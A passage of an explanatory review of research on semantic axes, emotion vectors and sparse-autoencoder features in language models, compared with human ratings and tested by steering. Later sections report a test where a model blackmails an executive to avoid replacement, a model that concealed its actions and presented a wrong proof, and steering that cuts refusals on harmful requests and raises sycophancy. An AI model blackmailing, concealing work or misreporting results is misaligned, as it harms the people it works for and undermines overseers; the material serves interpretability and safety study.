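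In another check, forty other students compared the scales directly, without rating any concepts. They saw two pairs of opposites, such as sharp–dull and relaxed–tense, and circled the word in the second pair that went better with "sharp". The evaluation factor was almost unchanged, with loadings that correlated at 0.97 across the two analyses. The correlation was 0.68 for activity and 0.45 for potency. Of the measures used on networks, concept ratings resemble the correlation of projections, which depends on the words in the sample, and direct comparison of the scales resembles the cosine between axes.

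Later studies found the three factors in many countries. They correspond to what emotion researchers call valence, dominance and arousal, as *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) notes.

### Semantic axes in word embeddings

Researchers found semantic axes in word embeddings before they looked for them in large language models. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) with the first, and lists later axes for properties such as size, danger and wealth.

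Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, built axes for gender, class and race by averaging the differences between the vectors of opposed words, such as "man" and "woman" or "rich" and "poor". They asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, including steak, opera and several first names, on the same three scales. In an embedding trained on Google News, an item's position on the gender axis correlated with its rating at 0.88. The correlation for race was 0.70, but only 0.17 in an embedding trained on digitised books. For class, the correlations in four embeddings ranged from 0.40 to 0.60. The study also proposed measuring the angle between two axes to see how closely a culture connects, say, masculinity with wealth.

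The same study warned against reducing a whole embedding to Osgood's three factors. The gender axis explained only 0.57% of the variation among all words in the Google News embedding, and the strongest component explained 3.65%. This is compatible with the survey results, because a few dozen rating scales can lie mostly in three dimensions of a space that has hundreds if the scales miss most of what distinguishes one word from another. For example, "surgeon" and "violinist" might get similar ratings on every scale.

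### The input embeddings of language models

Kozlowski and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to input embeddings, the starting vectors a language model looks up for each token before any layer processes the context. These vectors are part of the model's fixed weights, so the associations among them do not depend on the prompt. The study mainly used Google's Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B.

The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population. Each person rated some of 360 words, and each word received an average of 24 ratings per scale. The researchers kept the 301 words that are single tokens in the models, and 28 of the 40 scales. They dropped scales that nearly duplicated others, had too few usable antonyms or, like liberal–conservative, had ratings that varied too much for a reliable average. The study therefore compares the models with Americans'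 average associations for English words, and it omits some of the scales on which people disagree most.

Each axis was again the average difference between the two words in ten antonym pairs, but the researchers first scaled every difference to length 1, which gives each pair the same weight. A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its embedding and the axis. Across the 301 words, the correlation between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

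The study then compared the relations between scales. Twenty-eight scales form 378 pairs, and for each pair the survey gives one correlation, such as the extent to which people rate soft things as kind. The researchers calculated three corresponding numbers from the embeddings of Gemma 3 12B and correlated each set with the survey's:

| Measure of association in the model | Correlation with the survey's associations |
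|---|---|
| Correlation of projections, 301 survey words | 0.82 |
| Correlation of projections, whole vocabulary | 0.73 |
| Cosine between the axes | 0.76 |

The first figure is the easiest to achieve, because psychologists originally chose the survey words for their high variance on other psychological measures. The cosines use only the antonyms and still match nearly as well.

Many of the cosines were below 0.05, but many were between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in this 3,840-dimensional space would typically have cosines of about 0.016, and chance overlap would not reproduce the pattern of human associations. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, gave similar but somewhat weaker results. This fits the idea that the overlaps store meaning, although it doesn't exclude crowding.

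### How much of the match is evaluation?

A model could match the human pattern quite well by representing only how favourable each pole of a scale is. For example, the 1957 loadings can be used to estimate the 15 correlations among three evaluative scales (good–bad, kind–cruel and honest–dishonest) and three others (strong–weak, large–small and fast–slow). Estimates from the evaluation loadings alone correlate at about 0.86 with estimates from all three factors, even though the evaluation-only estimates miss the relation between strong–weak and large–small almost entirely. A match of 0.76 or 0.82 with the survey is therefore weak evidence that a model also represents potency and activity.

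The size of the match also depends on how the researchers orient the scales. Turning kind–cruel into cruel–kind reverses the sign of all its correlations, both in the survey and in the model. If some scales put the favourable pole first and others put it last, the correlations will be a mix of positive and negative, and a model that gets only the signs right will score well.

In the language models, the first three principal components of the words' scores on the 28 scales together explained between 40 and 55% of the variance. If the scales were unrelated and varied equally, three components would explain about 11%. The first component was clearly evaluation in all three Gemma models, as it was in the survey.

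The second component differed between the survey and the Gemma models. In the survey, it ran from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army", which suggests potency. In the Gemma models, it ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", and the scales that contributed most were blank–colourful and bland–savoury. Kozlowski and colleagues call this "vibrancy". One of the weaker factors in the 1957 thesaurus analysis of human ratings was similar, combining savoury–tasteless, colourful–colourless and interesting–boring. The third component in the Gemma models corresponded roughly to activity.

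### What whitening removes

Other researchers had proposed whitening to reduce the side effects of steering. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the average correlation between the words' scores and the human ratings fell by about 20%. They concluded that the overlaps between scales carry semantic information, because people's judgements of whether something is kind or beautiful draw on what the scales share.

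The drop could also come from noise. Whitening stretches the directions in which embeddings vary little until they count as much as the others. If those directions are mostly noise, the match with human ratings will get worse even if the overlaps carry no meaning. The 20% figure is also about the positions of words on individual scales, so it is only indirect evidence about the relations between scales.

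### The middle layers

Researchers usually monitor and steer language models at layers beyond the input embeddings, so in 2026 Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the comparison in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They used all 360 words and 32 scales from the same survey.

A word has no fixed vector in these layers, so the researchers had to produce one. They gave the model four short prompts about each word, including a request to define it, and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each prompt and then over the four prompts. This time they did not rescale the antonym differences when building the axes. They took the activations from layer 8 in the small model and layer 40 in the large one, about 30% and 50% of the way through. They chose these depths because the semantic structure was clear there in preliminary tests, so the results may be better than at a typical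 layer.

The match with individual ratings was closer than in the input embeddings, with correlations above 0.8 for the best scales and above 0.3 for the worst. The cosines between axes and the correlations of projections again followed the survey's pattern. Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, gave similar results.

The 3B model matched individual human ratings slightly better than the 70B model did. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared written ratings from five models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, with those of 20 people who had rated 766 words on ten dimensions. By contrast, larger models in this study gave more human-like ratings, although the improvement was uneven across dimensions. The two results are compatible, because a large model may use information in its answers that a straight line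 through one layer does not capture.

### Three components, together and one by one

Kozlowski and Boutyline applied principal component analysis to the words' projections and to the axes. If the 32 axes were perpendicular and equally long, each component would explain 1/32 of the variance, or 3.1%.

| | Share of variance explained by the first three components |
|---|---|
| Perpendicular axes | 9.4% |
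| Axes in Llama 3.1 70B | over 33% |
| Axes in Llama 3.2 3B | over 45% |
| Projections of the 360 words, both models | over 70% |

Random axes would give a slightly higher share than perpendicular ones, because the first components capture any overlap that occurs by chance. The share would be about 11% for 32 random directions in 3,072 dimensions, and about 20% if the activations effectively used only 100 dimensions. The share for the axes in both models is well above this.

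The projections probably have a higher share than the axes because the words vary most along directions that the scales have in common. The 70% therefore depends partly on which words the survey included.

The lower share in the 70B model is consistent with larger networks having more room to keep features apart, as in the toy networks. But comparing two models at different depths is not enough to establish a trend.

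The first component in the models matched the survey's evaluation component closely, but the second and third matched poorly when compared individually. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore used canonical correlation analysis to compare the two sets of three components as wholes. This method finds the combination of the survey's components and the combination of the model's components that agree best across the 32 scales, then finds a second and third pair in the remaining variation. All three correlations were high.

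With 32 scales and three components on each side, chance alone would give a first canonical correlation of around 0.45 if the two sets were unrelated, but a third of only about 0.1. The high third correlation is therefore good evidence that the models share more with people than the evaluation dimension. The overall match between the two sets of associations could not show this.

The poor match between individual components may not mean much. Potency and activity explained similar amounts of variance in the 1957 ratings, and when two components are nearly tied, a small change in the data can swap or mix them without affecting the space they span. A model could therefore represent both potency and activity even if no single component corresponds to either.

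### Steering a word and asking about another scale

Both studies also tested whether moving a word along one axis changes the model's judgement of it on another. The 2026 procedure, with "piano" as the word, has five steps:

1. Ask the model whether it associates "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", and begin its answer so that one of those two words should come next.
2. Read the model's scores for the two words and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1.
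3. Ask again, but add the beautiful–ugly axis to the activations at the word "piano", which occurs once in the question and once in the answer. The push is 0.33 times the length of the activation, at a single layer.
4. Subtract the first probability of "soft" from the second. Repeat with a push towards "ugly", and reverse the sign of that result so that it can be averaged with the first.
5. Average over all 360 words to get the spillover from beautiful–ugly to soft–hard, and compare it with the cosine between the two axes.

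With 32 scales and 31 other axes to steer along for each, this takes more than 700,000 steered answers per model. The researchers steered only at the word itself so that they could not directly raise the probability of "soft" where the model produces its answer. Any effect must pass from the altered "piano" through the later layers.

Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the cosine between two axes strongly predicted both the direction and size of the spillover. Pushing the model along one axis moves its answers on the other in the same direction if the axes point partly the same way, and in the opposite direction if they are opposed. Some of this follows from the geometry alone, as in the two-dimensional example with a cosine of 0.3.

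The 2025 study had found the same relation by changing the input embeddings. Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's embedding by 0.35 times its length and rescaled it to its original length. To reduce the effect of wording, they asked about each scale with ten antonym pairs, in both orders. In their example, moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also makes the model more likely to call it kind. In Gemma 3 1B, the average spillover between the most closely aligned axes was about 10 percentage points. The spillover was smaller in the 12B and 27B models, but still clearly related to the cosine between the axes.

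### Weaker steering in the larger model

Spillover was much smaller in Llama 3.1 70B than in Llama 3.2 3B, but steering also had only about a tenth of the effect on the scale it was aimed at. If pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" barely changes whether the model calls it beautiful, it is unlikely to change whether the model calls it soft. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore conclude that the large model is more resistant to steering in general, rather than that it keeps its features more separate.

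The comparison supports them but does not explain the resistance. The steering may have come too late, since the researchers applied it halfway through the large model's layers. By then, the model may already have copied information about the word to later positions in the text, which the steering did not reach.

Another possible explanation is that the effects were measured in probabilities. Suppose steering raises the score of "soft" relative to "hard" by one unit. If the model was undecided, the probability of "soft" rises from 50% to 73%. If the model was already 98% sure, it rises only to 99.3%, so the same steering looks more than 15 times weaker. Something similar happened in Qwen3 1.7B, where many spillover effects appeared close to zero because the original probabilities were close to 0 or 1. When Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the change in scores instead, the cluster around zero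 disappeared. If the 70B model is more certain of its answers than the 3B model, this could explain part of the tenfold difference.

### Overlaps that depend on how the axes are built

The size of an overlap also depends on how researchers construct the directions. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) built directions for four values that an answer about climate policy might emphasise: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and the interests of future generations. They built them in several ways, using the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same 1,255 questions.

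One method computed a direction for each value by subtracting the model's activations under a neutral prompt from those under a prompt to adopt a persona that cared about the value. These directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 with each other. Another method trained probes to detect which questions involved each value, and the cosines between the probes' directions were below 0.20. The two methods' directions for the same value had a cosine of less than 0.1.

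The four contrast directions probably overlap so much because they all contain whatever distinguishes opinionated text from neutral text. Each is the difference between a persona with strong opinions and a neutral answer. The axes in the two Kozlowski studies avoid this problem by subtracting one opposite from the other, but they may share a word-frequency component that looks like evaluation, because the favourable word of an English pair is often also the more common one.

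Pan and colleagues argue that overlap makes steering imprecise. To test this, they steered Llama 3.2 3B towards one value at a time. Judges then decided whether the steered or unsteered answer emphasized each of the four values more. A figure of 50% means no difference between the two answers.

| Directions used for steering | Steered answer emphasises the target value more | Steered answer emphasises the other values more |
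|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Contrast, corrected for overlap | 56.8% | 42.9% |
| Probe | 55.5% | 49.7% |

The correction removes the overlap between the directions, as subtracting 0.3v did in the two-dimensional example. It made steering more selective, so the overlap had some effect on the answers. But before the correction, steering along strongly overlapping directions did not increase the emphasis on the other values, and it was no less selective than steering along the nearly perpendicular probe directions.

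Here a high cosine did not guarantee a visible side effect, whereas on the semantic scales cosine and spillover were closely related. The form of the test may partly explain the difference. A model can call a piano both more beautiful and softer, but an answer that devotes more words to social justice has less room for economics, and this competition could cancel out positive spillover.

### Where evaluation spreads further than in people

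The word surveys are not well suited to finding associations that models have and people lack, because words differ on many scales at once. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, instead wrote sentences in which morality and grammar vary independently. They began with 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05.

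In several open models, ratings of grammar and morality were correlated, at 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. The closed models tested did not show this effect. Immoral content lowered the open models' ratings of grammar, but bad grammar hardly changed their moral ratings. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a grammatical sentence about paying for clean water projects.

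The same association was present in the activations. Cho and colleagues built directions for morality and grammar from separate sets of sentences and projected the test sentences onto them. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two projections correlated at up to 0.75. When they reversed each activation's component along the morality direction, the conflation in the models' ratings went away, which suggests that the direction contributed to it.

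They found a similar effect for prices, using sentences that mention a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as the watch on the nurse's wrist during the kidney donation. In Qwen2.5 7B, ratings of economic value correlated with ratings of morality at 0.73, and some closed models also showed the effect. This part of the study is less convincing because it used the object's retail price as the standard of comparison instead of human ratings of the sentences. A person might also say that a donated kidney has economic value regardless of the watch.

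The grammar result includes a proper comparison with people, which shows that evaluation influences the models' grammar judgements, while people keep the two separate. Cho and colleagues suspect differences in training, because models from the same family tended to resemble each other. Crowding does not seem to be the cause, since neither parameter count nor activation width predicted how strongly a model confused the two.

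## Emotion concepts in language models, compared with human ratings and steered

Emotions are a good test of whether associations in language models resemble those in people, because psychologists have a well-tested account of how emotions relate to each other. James Russell's circumplex model, proposed in 1980, arranges emotions in a circle using two dimensions, valence and arousal. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, like the evaluation factor in word ratings, and arousal runs from calm to excited. Fear is unpleasant and high in arousal, sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal, and contentment is pleasant and low in arousal.

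As with the months of the year, the angle between two emotions on the circle gives the strength and sign of their association. For example, with coordinates for valence and arousal, "excited" could be at (0.7, 0.7), "content" at (0.7, −0.7) and "depressed" at (−0.7, −0.7). The dot product of "excited" and "content" is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, because they have the same valence but opposite arousal. For "excited" and "depressed" it is −0.98, because they are opposite in both.

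Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, note that psychologists increasingly prefer to arrange emotions in a V shape rather than a circle. Neutral states sit at the point of the V, and arousal rises as feelings become more pleasant or more unpleasant.

### 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for this structure in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 205,200 short stories, 12 for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

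The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. The stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of topic. Because of the subtraction, a negative cosine between "joyful" and "sad" means that the two differ from the average emotion in opposite ways.

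To remove confounds, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the principal components p₁, p₂, … that explained half of the variance in its activations. They removed these components from each emotion vector v:

v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …

This removes directions along which activations vary even when no emotion is present, but it can't remove anything non-emotional that varies with emotion in the stories.

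The vectors for fear and anxiety were similar, as were those for joy and excitement and those for sadness and grief, while the vectors for joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. The first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the second separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

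The two components explain only about 41% of the variance, so the circle leaves out most of what distinguishes the vectors. For example, anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, but they fell into different clusters.

### The same map in another model

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. Claude again wrote the stories. Valence correlated with the human ratings at 0.72 and arousal at 0.67. With only 45 emotions, the difference between 0.72 and 0.81 could easily be due to chance.

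The cosines in Gemma were clearly graded. "Afraid" had a cosine of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.933 with "terrified". "Infatuated" had one fairly strong neighbour, "aroused", at 0.548, and no other above 0.28.

Much of this structure exists before the model does any processing. When Hollowell averaged the input embeddings of the words in each story, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.960, and the correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues expected a simple embedding model to show similar geometry, and they treat the match with human ratings as a sanity check. This match alone is therefore weak evidence that a model does anything with emotion concepts beyond recording which words go together.

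Hollowell also compared the cosines with how the vectors behave on ordinary text. For each of the 14,535 pairs of emotions, he correlated the two vectors' readings over about 830,000 tokens. These correlations matched the cosines at 0.907. Some of this agreement is expected because the two measures are mathematically related, but the result does show that the geometry is not specific to Claude's stories.

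### Predicting the effect of steering on preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues' preference experiment goes further by comparing a measured association with the effect of an intervention. They wrote 64 activities, including formatting data into tables and helping to defraud elderly people, and asked the model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, which made 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. They then converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their results against each other. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

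They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and read the emotion vectors at the words describing that activity. Across the 64 activities, the Elo score correlated with the "blissful" reading at 0.71 and with the "hostile" reading at −0.74.

In the steering experiment, they added an emotion vector to the activations at the words of half the activities, scaled to 0.5 times the typical length of an activation, and left the other half unchanged. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points would win about 77% of its contests against an activity that previously had the same rating, and one that loses 303 would win about 15%.

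The researchers steered with 35 emotion vectors. The effect of steering with each vector correlated with the vector's original association with preference at 0.85.

Given this figure, the model's choices probably depend on what these vectors measure, or on something that changes along with it. If the "hostile" vector responded to descriptions of harmful acts while the model rejected those acts for unrelated reasons, the correlation of −0.74 would still be real, but adding the vector to a harmless activity would not make the model avoid it. There would also be no reason for the vectors with the strongest correlations to have the largest effects, as they did.

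However, the 35 vectors are not independent tests. Sofroniew and colleagues chose them to include both positive and negative correlations with preference, and emotions of similar valence have similar vectors. Steering towards "blissful" also steers towards "joyful", so a single direction shared by pleasant emotions could produce most of the 0.85. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) points out that they never steered along the valence component, which would have tested this.

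Valence does not explain every effect of steering. In a test scenario, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and it did so 22% of the time without steering. The "desperate" vector increased blackmail and the "calm" vector reduced it. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced it, although they have opposite valence.

A direction can also change a model's choices without being necessary for them. Williams describes an experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that tracks how much the model prefers a task. Steering along it changed the model's choices, but removing it left ordinary choices almost unchanged. In a larger Qwen model, steering had no effect.

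### A plane for valence and arousal

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered directly along valence and arousal, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 211,225 text samples from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activation for neutral comments from the average for comments labelled with that emotion.

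They also asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion words. They then used regression to find the combination of principal components that best matched each set of ratings, and made the two axes perpendicular. The first component alone matched valence at 0.89, but no single component matched arousal above 0.54. Combining several components raised the figures to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, which is less impressive than it sounds because the regression had only 27 points to fit.

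Hollowell traced the difference between the weak match for arousal and the results for Claude and Gemma to the number of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions instead of 171, the second component in Gemma usually stopped matching arousal, and the median correlation fell to 0.43.

Sun and colleagues tested the axes on 44,728 English words that people had rated for valence and arousal. This test is harder because most of the words don't name emotions and none of the human ratings were used to build the axes.

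| Model and words compared with human ratings | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45 emotions | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 45 emotions | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, input embeddings only, 45 emotions | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 44,728 words | 0.71 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.71 means the valence axis accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings, while the figure for arousal is about 5%. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context that a single word lacks, which fits arousal's near absence from Gemma's input embeddings.

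The evidence for a circle is mixed. Sun and colleagues divided the emotions' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect ring would give an infinite ratio, and points spread evenly over a disc would give about 2.8. The ratio was 4.1 in Llama, 3.1 in Qwen3 8B and 2.8 in Qwen3 14B, so only Llama clearly has a ring. Choi and Weber, who included neutral text as a point on the map, found a V shape in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

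Steering also produced something like the V. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama towards pleasant valence, its text became more pleasant, but arousal also rose by 0.49 on a five-point scale, about as much as the 0.50 they got by steering arousal itself. Steering towards unpleasant valence raised arousal too, by 0.22. The two axes have a cosine of zero by construction, which would predict no change in arousal. A nonzero cosine would not predict both increases either, because it implies that reversing the steering reverses the effect.

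### Refusal, agreement and shared vocabulary

The arousal axis also affected behaviour with no obvious connection to emotion. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama refused 86.5% of the time without steering, 59.5% with arousal raised by 0.30, and 93.5% with arousal lowered by the same amount. At a strength of 0.45, refusals fell to about 5%, but a large share of the answers were no longer normal text.

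Raising arousal also made the model more likely to agree with a user's stated opinion. On questions about politics, raising arousal increased agreement from 78% to 84%, and lowering arousal reduced it to 61%. Valence had less consistent effects, and on one set of questions both raising and lowering it reduced agreement.

Random directions changed almost nothing. Three of the nine controls were random directions within the valence–arousal plane. It is unclear why these had so little effect, since a direction in that plane mixes valence and arousal and should usually have some.

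Sun and colleagues attribute the effects to shared vocabulary, an explanation they call lexical mediation. Llama began 83.4% of its refusals with "I", usually as part of "I can't", while compliant answers often began with "Here" or "Yes". In the part of the network that turns activations into word scores, the words typical of refusals are associated with low valence and low arousal. Steering towards high valence and high arousal therefore makes "Here" more likely relative to "I", and the rest of the answer follows from how it begins.

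To test this, they chose 21 such words and froze their scores at the values from the start of the answer, so that the model could not adjust them as it wrote. They compared refusals on HarmBench with and without lowering arousal by 0.10:

| | No steering | Arousal lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| 21 refusal and compliance words frozen | 26.0% | 44.0% |
| 21 random words frozen | 86.5% | 90.0% |

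Freezing the words prevented most refusals, so refusal depends on them. But the table doesn't show that steering works only through them. With the words frozen, lowering arousal increased refusals by 18 percentage points, compared with 3.5 when nothing was frozen. Under the explanation, valence should also have the stronger effect, because the two groups of words differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal. In the experiments, however, arousal gave more consistent control.

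The direction that best separates refusal from compliance in Llama has a cosine of only −0.021 with the arousal axis, close to the chance level, so the cosine would not have predicted these effects. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one route to refusal.

However, steering with the vectors for whole emotions increased refusals for both "joy" and "anger", although joy is pleasant and high in arousal and should have reduced them. This is likely because the emotion vectors all share a contrast with neutral text, as Pan and colleagues' contrast directions did. The valence and arousal axes lack this shared part because the researchers subtracted the average emotion vector before finding them.

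The results for agreement also differ between models. Sofroniew and colleagues found that "happy", "loving" and "calm" all made Claude more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or flatter the user. "Calm" is low in arousal, so if Claude followed Llama's pattern, "calm" would have made it less sycophantic. The arousal effect may not be general, though the tests were different too, since Claude wrote free answers to implausible claims and Llama chose between fixed options.

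### Emotions or situations?

A vector built from stories about desperate people may represent either desperation or having few options left. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the second interpretation fits the published results at least as well. On this view, models represent features of situations, such as how constrained an agent is or whether anyone is watching, and emotion vectors capture these features because people describe such situations in emotional language. Neither interpretation is evidence about whether a model feels anything.

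This is possible because of how researchers made the vectors. The stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, so the "desperate" vector can't simply represent eviction notices. But the stories had to show desperation without naming it, so they describe parts of the situation, such as bounced rent cheques, lost jobs and failed plans. They also describe bodily symptoms, and Hollowell found that on ordinary text, sixteen fear-related vectors in Gemma peaked on many of the same passages, typically descriptions of a racing heart.

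An experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues shows that an emotion vector can respond to a situation even when the situation conflicts with the emotion a speaker expresses. A user tells the model that they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. When the dose rises from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in the later layers, even though the user still says they feel good.

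Peiris adds evidence from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The "desperate" vector rose as that model tried to prove something unprovable, then fell when the model settled on a trivial solution. The "satisfied" vector rose as the model presented its final proof, which was wrong. This makes sense if the vectors follow whether the model has a way forward. But it is weaker evidence against interpreting the vectors as emotions than Peiris suggests, since people also feel relieved when they find a bad solution.

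Other results are harder to explain by situations alone. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote sentences that say only that one person feels one emotion and a second person feels another. When the text later referred to one of the two, the vector for that person's emotion became active again. The sentences describe no circumstances that could distinguish the two people, so the vector must be able to respond to the emotion itself.

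The two readings may not be fully separable. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that one function of emotions is to interpret situations in context. If so, even a genuine representation of fear should respond to an overdose.

Peiris proposes several tests. One uses episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic analysed these with SAE features, several of which represented concealment, but did not report the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, they would be missing an important part of what drives the model, though they could still represent emotions. Another test checks whether SAE features for cheating on a task become active before the "desperate" vector. If they do, desperation is less likely to be the cause of the cheating.

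A more direct test would vary emotion and situation independently, as Cho and colleagues did with morality and grammar. Some stories would show a calm person with no options left, and others a desperate person with several options. Researchers could then build one vector for the emotion and another for the situation, and steer with each in the blackmail scenario. If only the situation vector increased blackmail, the original "desperate" vector would have been a proxy for the situation.

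## Features found without labels: geometry, co-occurrence and interference

Semantic axes and emotion vectors reveal associations only between concepts that a researcher has named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own features, often tens of thousands of them, so researchers can compare every pair to find those that point in similar directions. However, the angle between two SAE features depends on the SAE as well as on the model.

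### Two measures of association between SAE features

Every entry in an SAE's dictionary has a direction, and the simplest measure of association between two entries is the cosine between their directions. The alternative is co-activation, or how often two features are active in the same stretch of text. Co-activation resembles word co-occurrence, but it depends on what the model and the SAE detect rather than on the words. For example, a feature for sarcasm can co-occur with a feature for politics even if neither is tied to particular words.

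Common features will often be active together by accident, so researchers convert the counts into a coefficient. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a · a′ · b · b′)

Here m₁₁ is the number of passages in which both features are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The numbers of passages in which the first feature is active and inactive are a and a′, and b and b′ are the same counts for the second feature.

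Suppose a "recipe" feature is active in 200 of 10,000 passages and an "oven temperature" feature in 100. If the two were unrelated, they would be active together in about 2 passages. The table compares four coefficients for that case and for a case in which they are active together in 80.

| Coefficient | 80 shared passages | 2 shared passages (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.56 | 0 |
| Jaccard (shared passages ÷ passages with either) | 0.36 | 0.01 |
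| Overlap (shared passages ÷ passages with the rarer feature) | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Simple matching (passages where both or neither are active ÷ all passages) | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Simple matching barely distinguishes the two cases because most features are inactive most of the time.

### Lobes of related features

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used both measures to make an early map of an SAE's features. The SAE had about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 41 active on each token. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text and code, through the model in blocks of 256 tokens. They counted two features as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block, even on different tokens.

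The researchers then grouped the features using only the co-occurrence counts, and called the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

Because the lobes contained no geometric information, Li and colleagues could test whether features in the same lobe also had similar directions. They grouped the features again, this time by cosine similarity, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features it had not seen, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions. Of the coefficients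 they tried, phi gave the best match between lobes and geometry, although all of them picked out the code and mathematics lobe.

These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the association is, because the number of standard deviations grows with the number of features. Across 16,000 independent cases, a correlation of only 0.1 would be about 13 standard deviations from zero.

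Lobes are a coarse kind of association, because a feature is either in a lobe or not. The study also has some evidence of graded association: pairs of features that were closer in direction tended to have higher phi coefficients. This pattern was weaker in layer 0, where many features respond to a single token.

The uneven spread of feature directions across the space could in principle account for some of their closeness, but the estimated effect is too small to explain large cosines. In layer 12, the variance of the feature directions along successive principal components fell off as a power law, with an exponent of about −0.47 over the first hundred components. If the same law held for all 2,304 dimensions, the typical cosine expected by chance would rise from 0.021 to about 0.029.

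Since word statistics alone can put related words close together, we should expect co-occurring features to be close too. Li and colleagues say that they have not explained why the structure forms. They used shuffled labels and random directions as controls, but an untrained network would have been a more demanding control. SAEs can find interpretable-looking features even in networks with random weights, possibly because such networks preserve structure already in the text.

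### Parallelograms, mostly hidden

Li and colleagues also looked for a more specific pattern, in which four points form a parallelogram or a trapezoid. If a model represents "capital of" as a direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should be the same as the step from Switzerland to Bern, and the four points should form a parallelogram. A familiar example from word embeddings is man, woman, king and queen. If the two steps have the same direction but different lengths, the shape is a trapezoid.

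To search for such shapes, they computed the differences between pairs of SAE features and grouped similar differences together, but found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's own activations in an early layer for words with known relations, such as country and capital. The strongest component of the differences between these activations mainly tracked word length. This distorted the shape formed by one set of four words, because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three.

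The parallelograms became much clearer when the researchers removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis. This method finds directions that separate known groups widely relative to the spread within each group. Some of the improvement therefore results from the method itself, which is given the pairs that are supposed to share a relation. The clear parallelograms were also found in activations, using named relations, so they are not evidence that the SAE's features form such shapes without labels.

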